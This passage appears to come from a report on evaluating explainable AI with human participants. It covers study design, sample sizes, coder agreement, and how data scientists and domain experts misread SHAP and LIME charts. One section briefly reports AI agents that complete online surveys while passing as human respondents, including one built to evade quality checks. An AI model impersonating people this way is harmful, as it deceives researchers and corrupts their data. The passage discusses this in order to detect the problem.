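Self-report is defensible because a bank needs to know more than whether its officers understand an explanation. It also needs to know whether they find the explanation tiring to read, whether the wording seems clear to them and whether they are willing to use it, and officers are the best source on all three. An accurate chart will not help them if they find it so exhausting that they stop opening it. Hoffman and colleagues recall that developers of early medical systems added explanations because doctors would not accept a computer's diagnosis on faith. To measure willingness, Hoffman and colleagues recommend observing whether people adopt a system as well as asking them, since someone may praise a tool and never use it.

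This defence works as long as researchers report these ratings as measures of effort, clarity or willingness. The ratings can differ from one another, as they did for counterfactuals in the loan study, and averaging them would have hidden the difference.

Ratings can also reveal problems early, before there is a model to test people on. In the October study, people gave "hearing (right)" a low understandability score, although hearing is a familiar concept. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that the units were unfamiliar. A bank that got such a result could add a definition before building anything. Later, ratings can guide interviews. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, domain experts filled in an adapted System Causability Scale after each round of work with an AI agent, and the researchers based detailed follow-up questions on the answers.

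Ratings are the wrong measure for a requirement that officers interpret the output correctly, such as the one in Article 14, because officers can believe they understand the output when they don't. The bank could still ask officers to rate their understanding just before they take its ten-question test. Those who rate themselves highly and then fail need the most attention, because they see no reason to ask for help.

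## Running a study: participants, tasks and sample size

Most research on explainable AI reports no test with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers with terms like "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

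The real share is probably higher, because the search did not include "user study", a common name for these tests, and missed any test that a paper described only in its main text. But Suh and colleagues point out that even if the share were ten times as high, it would be only 7%. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which only one in five had involved users.

The main reasons are cost and access to experts. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) paid each data scientist $40 for a session that lasted 68 minutes on average, and 290 people filled in a screening survey to yield 23 who completed the study. Some experts refuse for reasons that money may not overcome. Eight sleep specialists took part in the study in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), but many others declined because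 they feared that AI would take their jobs or that they would give away their expertise. Other researchers see no need for a test. Suh and colleagues found papers that called a method explainable by design, or assumed it was clear because its explanations were short or in plain language.

### Who takes part and what they do

A bank that wants to test an explanation must first choose participants. Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral (2023), in *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI*, distinguish end users, whom researchers can recruit online in large numbers, from small audiences such as data scientists and regulators. Paid online participants are reasonable stand-ins for loan applicants but poor ones for credit officers. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a review of 97 papers with user studies, warns against testing explanations for bank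 customers only on computer science students, because they may already know how such explanations work.

Many studies report too little about their participants for readers to judge whether they were suitable. Only 34 of the 121 studies covered by *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reported what participants knew about AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends reporting objective signs of expertise, such as years of experience, and repeating studies with different groups.

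The bank also has to decide whether each person sees one kind of explanation or all of them. Just over 55% of the studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* gave each person one condition, about 30% gave everyone all the conditions, and the rest combined the two designs. Showing everyone all the explanations requires fewer people, but researchers have to vary the order, because people may carry over what they learned from one explanation to the next. Either design should include a condition with no explanation, as in the simulation tests, because otherwise one method will score best even if none of them helps.

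The last choice is whether to test people on real work or on a proxy task. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes a test on real work, in which fraud analysts accepted or declined actual online payments with the help of a model already in use. Such tests can still have design flaws. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) criticises earlier studies with experts for failing to isolate the effect of the explanations, or for measuring success in ways that did not match the aims of the job. Its own fraud-detection study corrected such flaws and reached different conclusions from earlier work. A bank could make the second mistake by counting correct loan decisions when a default costs it far more than a lost customer.

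### When a proxy task misleads

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a proxy task with a real decision. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, and the question for each was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers for half of the meals by showing four similar plates. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

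In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, another 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw it without, and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
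| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI went wrong | 40% with plates, 41% with ingredients | 63% with plates, 48% with ingredients |

The most important difference was that similar plates helped people overrule the AI's mistakes, and the proxy task did not reveal it. A designer relying on ratings from the real task would have chosen the ingredient lists, which were worse for this purpose. The proxy task's ratings favoured the better explanation, but nobody could have known it was better without running the real task. Each person saw only three mistakes per type of explanation, so the last row is based on few answers. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

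Prediction tasks and decision tasks may give different results because they require different amounts of mental effort. People who have to predict an AI's decision must study the explanation, whereas people who have a decision to make, such as a credit officer with a queue of applications, can skip it and accept the AI's recommendation.

The real task also shows why the control groups matter. People answered 46% of the questions correctly without the AI, 68% with its recommendation, and 74% with both its recommendation and an explanation. Without the recommendation-only group, the explanations would have seemed to add 28 percentage points instead of 6.

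### How many people to test

The number of participants a study needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose the bank gives one group of officers an explanation and another group none, then asks both groups ten questions. It would adopt the explanation if it raised the average score by at least one question, and a pilot suggests that scores have a standard deviation of 2. The effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation, here 0.5. For a significance limit of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, the number of officers in each group is approximately

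n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63,

where 1.96 comes from the significance limit and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The bank needs about 126 officers in total. If it could halve the effect it wants to detect, it would need four times as many.

The bank would need far fewer officers if it tested each one both with and without the explanation, on different questions. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, it would need about 32 officers in total. An exact calculation adds one or two people to each of these figures, because the bank has to estimate the standard deviation from its sample.

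Many studies are too small to detect such an effect. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports an average of 34.5 participants per study. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* cites a review of research on expertise in which most studies had only five to ten experts.

With twelve officers, six in each group, a difference would have to be about 3.6 questions out of ten for the bank to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If all twelve took both versions of the test, a difference of about 1.8 questions would be enough. A result of "no significant difference" from such a small study would be weak evidence about whether the explanation helps.

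A dozen experts are enough to discover common problems. If 20% of the bank's officers would misread a SHAP value of +2.5 for debt as advice to borrow more, the chance that at least one of twelve does so is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. But twelve is too few to estimate precisely how common the mistake is. If three of the twelve make it, the 95% confidence interval for all officers runs from about 5% to 57%. The bank should change the explanation after such a result, but should not report that a quarter of its officers misread it.

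Researchers can also find effects that aren't there by testing until a result becomes significant or by choosing which participants to exclude after seeing the data. To prevent this, Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral recommend pre-registration, which means publishing the hypotheses, planned analysis and sample size before collecting data. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* also recommends it.

### Thinking aloud and interviews

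In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking while they work, and researchers often interview them afterwards. These methods suit small groups of experts because they show how someone reached an answer. In the study by Naqvi and colleagues, for example, novices scored slightly higher than experts on questions about a model, and the recordings suggested that the difference came from how thoroughly each group had inspected the charts.

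To analyse the transcripts, researchers attach short labels, called codes, to passages. An officer's remark that "a positive number means the debt helped" might get the code "misreads sign". In open coding, researchers make up the codes as they read, then group related ones into themes. In Naqvi and colleagues' study, three researchers did this independently for all 23 transcripts and met regularly to compare notes.

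Where a study counts codes, its readers need to know whether another person would have assigned the same ones. Suppose two coders go through 50 remarks by officers and mark those that misread the explanation:

| | Coder B: misreading | Coder B: no misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: misreading | 10 | 5 |
| Coder A: no misreading | 5 | 30 |

They agree on 40 remarks, or 80%, but some of this agreement would arise by chance. Each coder marks 30% of the remarks as misreadings, so if they were assigning codes at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders get beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have got:

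κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By common conventions, 0.52 is only moderate agreement, so these coders should define "misreading" more precisely and try again. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two coders.

Xu and Malkin (2026) report the whole process for written survey answers in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. Two researchers drew up separate lists of codes, merged them, and independently recoded every answer. Their agreement was 0.65 on a related measure that allows several codes per answer, and they then settled the remaining conflicts. Naqvi and colleagues did not calculate agreement because they used codes to develop themes, not as fixed labels. That is reasonable for a study that describes ways of working, but a claim that seven of twelve officers misread a chart would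 need an agreement figure.

Thinking aloud may change what people do. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud during the real decision task, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants pay more attention to them. The participants were also mostly graduate students, unlike those in the online experiments, which could also explain the difference. A bank can avoid the problem by measuring accuracy with officers who work in silence and using think-aloud sessions with others to find out why mistakes happen.

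### Participants who answer with AI

All these methods assume that the answers come from the participants. Naqvi and colleagues first recruited through public forums and LinkedIn, using a test of AI knowledge to select people. They received 400 responses with high scores, but in interviews most of these people turned out to know much less than their scores implied, and they were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded the whole round. They had also asked people to rate their own AI literacy, but almost everyone rated themselves highly, so the scale could not separate novices from experts. These people had a reason to exaggerate, so the problem may lie more with paid recruitment than with the scale.

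For the second round, the researchers recruited people through university newsletters, industry groups and personal networks. The participants were genuine but came from a narrow group. All 23 were between 21 and 30 years old, and 21 had a graduate degree.

How common AI use is in online surveys depends on the platform and on what researchers count as AI use. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use when someone both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked German participants whether they had used AI. Two other studies looked for AI agents, which complete a survey without a person. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* had 5,200 respondents, and *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey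 platforms* compared seven platforms. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives the results of that comparison for individual platforms.

| What the study counted | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected AI help with written answers (Xu and Malkin) | 83.7% | 8% on Prolific |
| Admitted using AI to write or choose answers (*Hybrid Panels*) | Not studied | 6% on Prolific |
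| Detected as agents (*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality*) | 11–16% | At most 1% |
| Failed tests for AI agents (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding*) | 40% | 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch |

The two studies of agents disagree. The higher estimates surely count some humans as agents, since 2.4% of people whom the researchers had verified in person also failed the tests. Prolific paid for the study with the lower estimates and supplied its detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who built an agent in 2025 that evaded standard quality checks, objects in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that outsiders cannot check the tool. On the better platforms, people who consult a chatbot are probably still a bigger problem than agents, but this could change quickly. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev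 and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily caught simple AI use but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. Combining several behavioural clues worked better.

When participants use chatbots to answer a test of understanding, their answers can hide the effect of an explanation. Suppose an explanation raises scores by 10 points among people who answer for themselves but doesn't change the scores of those who use a chatbot. If 8% of participants use one, the measured benefit is 9.2 points. If 83.7% do, the measured benefit is 1.6 points, and the researchers would probably conclude that the explanation does not work.

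No simple precaution reliably stops participants from using AI. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use it, suspected cases fell from four in 50 to none, a drop small enough to be due to chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. They recommend recording keystrokes, with participants' consent, and asking directly about AI use. Many researchers may not notice the problem. In the survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), only 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online had seen any they thought came from AI, and those with more experience reported this more often.

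*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates tasks with a lot of text as the most vulnerable, and sessions with supervision or identity checks as less vulnerable. A bank can therefore test its own officers in a supervised room with little risk. Tests with applicants recruited online need more care, and the bank could interview some of these applicants briefly by video to check that they can explain their answers.

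### Shared designs from Dagstuhl

Even well-run studies are hard to compare when each measures something different. At a spring 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications. The seminar's report, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's *Explainability in Focus*, proposes a common order of work in which researchers check an explanation's fidelity and its stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations, before testing it on people.

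The report also recommends pairing self-ratings with tests of understanding, and analysing each question separately, because a total score can hide a question that nearly everyone gets wrong.

Participants worked out three example studies. In the most detailed one, nurses choose which of ten patients should get the only free bed in intensive care. They decide alone, then see an AI's ranking and may change their minds. One group sees only the ranking, a second also sees counterfactuals, and a third sees feature attributions. The AI is right in 80% of the cases, and the researchers report results separately for correct and incorrect cases. A bank could use this design almost unchanged, with loan applications in place of patients.

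Deciding before seeing the AI's score can itself help people catch its mistakes, as the apartment-price experiments suggested. If a bank's officers normally see the score first, its study should include a group that does so too. The bank would also need to adjust the number of errors. For a second example study, on tumour images, Stumpf and colleagues advise including only three mistakes among 20 images, so that doctors do not lose trust in the AI. With twelve doctors split between two groups, each group has 18 chances to catch a mistake, and one careless doctor would account for a sixth of them. A bank with few officers would do better to keep the error rate realistic and give each officer more cases.

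## How data scientists understand explanations

Few of the data scientists researchers have tested could say what common explanation charts show, even though data scientists should be the easiest readers to explain a model to. They know what a model is, work with charts, and can check an explanation by running code. In one experiment, practitioners with explanation tools understood a model less well than practitioners without them.

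### What they need explanations for

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people who worked with machine learning at 20 companies, including banks. The interviewees wanted explanations to check and improve a model, to support decisions or learn about the subject being modelled, and to build their own and other people's trust in the model.

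Data scientists began their checks before they had a model. In finance, they reviewed the candidate features with business analysts, and some wrote a document with auditors explaining what each feature meant and why using it was lawful. Once they had a model, they tested it on cases where they knew what it should do and looked for odd cases where it might fail. They also ranked its features by importance. One interviewee found the top features banal and learned more from the fifth or sixth. For example, a bank would learn little from seeing that income matters to its credit model, but if the applicant's account number ranked sixth, the bank would have found an error.

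Some faults lie outside the model. One interviewee described struggling to tell whether a fault came from the model or the software around it. If a faulty data feed turned our applicant's debt of £8,000 into £80,000, a SHAP chart would correctly show that debt lowered the score, but the data scientist would still have to check the input to find the error.

Many interviewees said persuading others often took precedence over their own understanding. Bank staff who deal with customers wanted reasons they could act on to turn refusals into approvals. Data scientists found it hard to tell what these colleagues didn't know. They also had doubts about LIME and SHAP. One called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed from run to run.

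In *How to explain it to data scientists?*, Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025) asked in more detail what explanations should contain. They showed 12 data scientists at Siemens diagrams of the information they could get from a hypothetical system for building and maintaining models. The data scientists asked for much more, including how balanced the training data was, how the system had cleaned it, and under what conditions the model would run. One suggested grouping recurring symptoms, such as a performance score that drops on one machine every Monday from 6 to 9 am. Another wanted faults explained in causal order, from the circumstances to the symptom, the cause and the repair.

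In a second round, the same 12 people ranked five purposes of an explanation. Understanding why the system had chosen an outcome came first, with a mean rank of 2.2, and judging the outcome's accuracy came last, with 3.2. Eleven of the 12 agreed that the revised diagrams would help data scientists decide with confidence, but the participants had helped to revise them. The study is good evidence of what data scientists ask for, but it did not test whether they could understand or use the information.

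In both sets of interviews, data scientists seemed to find an explanation understandable if they could trace an output back through the model to the data and check each step. In Speith and colleagues' terms, they need to assess and intervene. The counterfactual "With no existing debt, your score would have been 76" gives them little more than one point to check.

### Reading the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use explanation charts to find errors. The researchers asked six data scientists about common problems in their work, planted those problems in census data on income, and watched 11 other people look for them. Six of these people had charts of an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), the glass-box model that adds up one curve per feature. The other five had SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model.

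One planted error imitated a common way of filling in missing values. The researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so the charts showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants showed any suspicion. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three noticed that two features recorded the same facts about education, and one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. The researchers counted any sign of confusion as finding the problem, so these counts are generous. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

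The data scientists did much better when a question pointed to the problem. When asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, 10 of the 11 raised doubts.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Each saw charts from one of the two tools, had access to a tutorial, and later described in their own words what the axes meant. One axis of every chart showed a score for how much a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

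| Description of the score axis | Chart for one case | Chart for one feature | Chart for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

The top row probably understates what people knew, because someone who writes "SHAP value" towards the end of a 44-minute survey may be tired rather than ignorant. The bottom row is more worrying. Around half of the descriptions were wrong, and many of these people mistook the score for the model's prediction or the true answer. A data scientist at our bank would make the same mistake if they read +17.5 for income as a credit score of 17.5.

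Participants trusted the model much more than they understood it. About two-thirds rated it as closer to ready for use than not. Some participants saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it no less ready for use. Earlier, one of the 11 observed participants had given a reason for trusting SHAP that was unrelated to its output: "I guess this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right."

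In this survey, people who rated their understanding of the charts higher did better on four questions about reading them, with a correlation of 0.49. People with more machine learning experience also read the charts better and were less willing to put the model into use.

### Working with and without explanation tools

Unlike the survey, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included a group without explanations. The researchers divided 119 practitioners into five groups and gave everyone a notebook with the income data and a trained model. Participants then answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which feature they would remove if they had to, and which change to a person's details would make the model predict a high income.

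Two groups saw ready-made charts, from either an EBM or SHAP. Two other groups used interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, that let people edit a case and see how the prediction changes. The control group had a boosted-tree model without charts and had to find or write code for any explanation they wanted. Everyone could open one hint per question.

| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints opened (of 5) | Correct answers |
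|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59.2% |
| EBM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44.2% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42.4% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 40.9% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 41.7% |

Kaur and colleagues report that the groups with tools took a fifth of the time and were 17% less accurate than the control group. The 17% is a difference in percentage points. The four groups with tools averaged 42.3%, almost 17 points below the control group, so they gave about 28% fewer correct answers. The control group got about three of the five questions right, and the others got about two.

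A score of two out of five is very poor here, because people would average that by guessing. Each question had five options, and two of them counted as correct.

Users of the interactive tools spent as little time as those who saw only charts, reported more effort and did no better. One user complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". The researchers had expected the tools to keep people engaged and make them think harder.

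The control group had explanations too, so these results don't show that explanations are harmful in themselves. For at least one question, the control group's hint contained the same chart that the other groups saw from the start. The control group also read more documentation and wrote more code, which must account for some of the extra time. The experiment therefore compares practitioners who got explanations immediately with practitioners who had to work for them. Hints alone cannot explain the gap, since users of the interactive tools opened just as many.

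### Experts and novices

Lack of experience may not explain why practitioners misread explanations. After discarding a first round of recruits who had used AI, Naqvi and colleagues watched 12 experts and 11 novices explore data on Titanic passengers with SHAP charts. Participants then answered ten questions about the data and the model, using any method they liked. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%. Their confidence was almost the same, at 5.95 and 6.1 out of 7.

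The researchers report no significance test for the 6.7-point gap. Judging by the spread of the scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 points in the novices'. The result therefore doesn't establish that novices do better, but it makes a large expert advantage on these questions unlikely. The "experts" had scored at least 67% on a test of AI knowledge, but they were not veterans, since no one in the study was older than 30.

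Novices spent more of the session on the SHAP tutorial than experts did (12.1% compared with 8.7%). They examined every chart and returned to the same ones before answering, and they tended to treat SHAP as the truth. Experts began with their own ideas about the data, studied one chart of each kind and skimmed the rest. Many then decided they understood enough and stopped looking.

Experts' scepticism sometimes misled them. When a chart looked odd because of a problem in the data or the model, several experts blamed SHAP and trusted it less. Only two realised that the chart showed a real problem. If an error in a bank's data made scores jump at one age, a novice might accept the jump because SHAP shows it, and an expert might dismiss the chart because the jump makes no sense, so both would miss the error. Naqvi and colleagues suggest that novices and experts record their interpretations separately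 and then compare them, though they did not try this.

### Settling for a good-enough answer

Kaur and colleagues attribute their 2024 results to bounded rationality, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon. People have limited time, information and mental capacity, so they rarely look for the best answer. Instead they "satisfice", taking the first answer that meets their own standard. This often works well, for example when a diner orders the most popular dish. But a data scientist at our bank who satisfices might look only at the average curve for debt and miss that this applicant's own curve is much flatter up to £8,000.

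Several findings fit this account. People who saw ready-made charts spent little time and effort on them, and most of their wrong answers were the ones that looked most obvious on the chart. More accurate participants were slightly less confident in their answers (a correlation of −0.25), as one would expect if confidence makes people stop early. The experts who stopped once they understood "enough" were also satisficing.

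Other findings fit the theory less well. Of the 470 answers from people with tools, 25% were the fully accurate option, 60% were one of three merely plausible options, and 15% were plainly wrong. Blind guessing would give 20%, 60% and 20%, so the share of plausible answers is not by itself evidence of satisficing. Kaur and colleagues also used the theory to predict that interactive tools would lead to more time, less effort and better answers, but they found none of these. They then described the users of these tools as "surviving", meaning that the tools were so tiring that people fell back on shortcuts. This may be true, but they stretched the theory to cover both easy and exhausting tools after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

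Poor training is the most obvious alternative explanation. In Kaur and colleagues' 2020 survey, experienced people read the charts better, and half the participants could not describe a score that the tutorial explained. But in the 2024 experiment, experience with machine learning or with explanation tools did not predict whether people satisficed, though it made them a little less likely to choose the answer that looked obvious on the chart.

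The charts could also be at fault. Participants in 2020 complained of unexplained numbers and of scales that differed between charts, and those with EBM charts read them more accurately than those with SHAP charts. In 2024, however, the two kinds of chart led to similar scores, 44.2% and 42.4%. This may be because the 2020 survey asked people to read something off a chart, such as the third most important feature, whereas the 2024 experiment asked them to reason about the model. Clearer charts seem to help people more with reading the charts than with reasoning about the model.

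These explanations are compatible. Bounded rationality can explain why people stop after a glance, while poor training and confusing charts can explain why they learn so little from it. To separate their effects, researchers would have to give everyone the same charts and vary only the reasons to keep looking, for example by paying half the participants for correct answers. Naqvi and colleagues cite a similar experiment, in which people's over-reliance on AI depended on the difficulty of the task, the clarity of the explanation and the incentives. This result favours a version of bounded rationality in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

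Without waiting for a better test, a bank could ask its data scientists to write down what they expect a chart to show before they open it, or to confirm one conclusion from each chart by running the model.

### When two explanation methods disagree

Many data scientists already compare explanations from different methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

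Nearly all of them thought that the numbers from LIME and SHAP were not comparable, so they did not expect the values to match. They looked at which features came out on top, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Suppose the bank has a larger model, and LIME and SHAP give these top three features for one refusal:

| Rank | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
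| 1 | Missed payments (−) | Missed payments (−) |
| 2 | Existing debt (−) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Income (−) | Existing debt (+) |

Feature agreement is the share of the top features that appear in both lists, here 3/3. Rank agreement counts only the shared features in the same position, which gives 1/3. Sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, which gives 2/3. A data scientist who compared only the feature names would conclude that the two methods agreed perfectly.

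Krishna and colleagues applied such measures to six explanation methods. On a dataset about criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some cases. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data with 20 features, though partly because longer lists have more ways to differ. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two other methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of almost zero.

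The researchers also showed pairs of explanations to about 25 people who worked or did research in machine learning, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose the SHAP explanation in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved one. SHAP's popularity may explain this better than its fidelity, which the participants could not check.

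When two explanation methods disagree, choosing between them is often a mistake, because both can be right. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and concluded that only the first gave a reason to trust the model. But two methods could also give our applicant's debt opposite signs. LIME would probably give it a negative number, because the score falls as this applicant's debt rises, whereas SHAP gives +2.5, because it compares the debt with the average. Even two SHAP calculations can have opposite signs if the analysts choose different comparisons.

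Some disagreements come from error, for example when LIME gives a different result each time it runs. A data scientist can detect this by repeating the calculation. If the results are stable, the next step is to state the question precisely. To find out how a larger debt would change the prediction, the data scientist can run the model again with that debt, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and does not need either chart.

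## How domain experts understand explanations

Credit officers rarely write code, but they know things about lending that a data scientist may not, such as why a lender might worry less about £8,000 owed on a car than about the same amount owed on credit cards. When the model gives our applicant a score of 70, an officer wants to know whether it treated the debt as a sensible lender would. The officer must then decide whether to refuse the loan, override the model or ask for more documents.

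Doctors and teachers have similar priorities. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary AI systems that recommend drug doses or place students in computer science courses. They most often asked for something to check the AI against, such as clinical guidelines, research papers or state teaching standards. One doctor would use a model more if it followed "the same line as what I would do", and did not mind if the developers had made wrong assumptions, as long as the answer was right and matched their own thinking.

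*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review which found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations could raise clinicians' trust, while explanations that were confusing or did not suit the task could have no effect or lower it.

Domain experts can find faults that data scientists miss by checking a model against what they know about the field. Most of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues observed did not question a sudden jump in predicted income at age 38, whereas an expert on wages would probably ask why it was there. But experts who compare a chart with this knowledge can also end up judging the subject itself and learning nothing about the model.

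### Mycologists and a mushroom model

In a study at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) interviewed 39 people about a model that sorts edible mushrooms from inedible or poisonous ones. Thirteen were experts on fungi, including researchers, growers and moderators of online identification groups, and most of these experts held an official Polish certificate in identifying mushrooms. Eight were students of computing and related subjects, and 18 studied social sciences or humanities.

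The model, a set of boosted trees, classified 99.97% of the test cases correctly. Everyone saw the same 14 slides, which included statistics about the data, SHAP and LIME charts, two anchor rules and a counterfactual, and thought aloud while answering questions about each one. The students also classified three mushrooms using what they had learned and sorted the slides by usefulness. *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experts did neither. Because the experts have no test scores, the comparison with students rests on what people said and how they filled in a questionnaire.

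All 13 experts said that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species. The model had 20 facts about each mushroom, such as cap diameter and stalk colour, but not its species. The experts therefore used the charts mainly to judge the data. Ten speculated about how the model had worked out the species or how better data would help it do so. When a chart conflicted with what they knew about fungi, they stopped examining it.

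Some experts talked about the biology of fungi instead of interpreting the charts. Bobek and colleagues call this "omission" and saw it only among experts. Some of these experts could not read the charts and relied on what they already knew. Others refused to read them, arguing that nobody could identify a species from the features shown, or therefore judge whether a mushroom was safe. Credit officers might similarly change the subject because they do not understand SHAP bars or because the model does not account for an applicant's recent job loss.

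The experts had good grounds for their objection. *Mushroom data creation, curation, and simulation to support classification tasks* notes that many field guides advise against simple rules for deciding what is edible. The model's high accuracy does not refute the objection either. The data contain 61,069 mushrooms from 173 species, an average of 353 per species, and include artificial examples generated from descriptions in a guidebook. The researchers drew the test cases at random from this collection, so the 99.97% accuracy is very little evidence of how well the model would classify mushrooms of other species.

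One anchor slide, which listed conditions under which the model would answer "edible" 97.2% of the time, illustrates the danger. The model would class about one in 36 of the mushrooms that met those conditions as inedible or poisonous. Yet students in both groups found the anchors readable and useful, and none discarded the anchor slides.

The three groups struggled with different things:

| Group | Difficulties that stood out | Questionnaire ratings |
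|---|---|---|
| Social science and humanities students | Colours, axes and missing background material; uncertainty and tiredness | Rather legible, rather incomprehensible, rather difficult |
| Computing students | Unreadable charts and apparent discrepancies; confusion | Rather legible, rather understandable, moderately or rather difficult |
| Experts | Features that do not identify a species; feeling overwhelmed, more often than students did | Rather legible, rather understandable, moderately difficult |

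Ordinary statistics also caused trouble. Students most often wanted a different format for the table of averages and the SHAP swarm plot, which draws a dot for every case. They also wanted more explanation of the histograms and box plots. Most people in all three groups said these were the hardest data visualisations they had ever seen. The experts' ratings are particularly hard to take at face value, because the experts called the explanations understandable even though some of them had avoided interpreting the charts.

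Bobek and colleagues describe full comprehension as a circle. A reader deciphers the explanation, works out what lies behind it (the model, its data and real mushrooms), and combines the two in a mental picture. In their view, neither students nor experts completed the circle. Students got stuck on the charts and rarely connected them with real mushrooms. Experts connected the charts directly with real mushrooms but skipped the model.

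The evidence about the experts is weaker than this suggests, because the interviewers asked what each chart showed about how to tell edible mushrooms from inedible or poisonous ones. That question is about mushrooms rather than the model, and "it depends on the species" is a correct answer to it. To find out whether experts understood the model, the interviewers would have had to ask which features it relied on.

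The slides may also have misled people. In the swarm plot, zero separates values that push the model towards "poisonous" from values that push it towards "edible". According to Bobek and colleagues' description, the legend presented zero as the boundary between features of significant and minor importance, so anyone who relied on it would have misread the chart.

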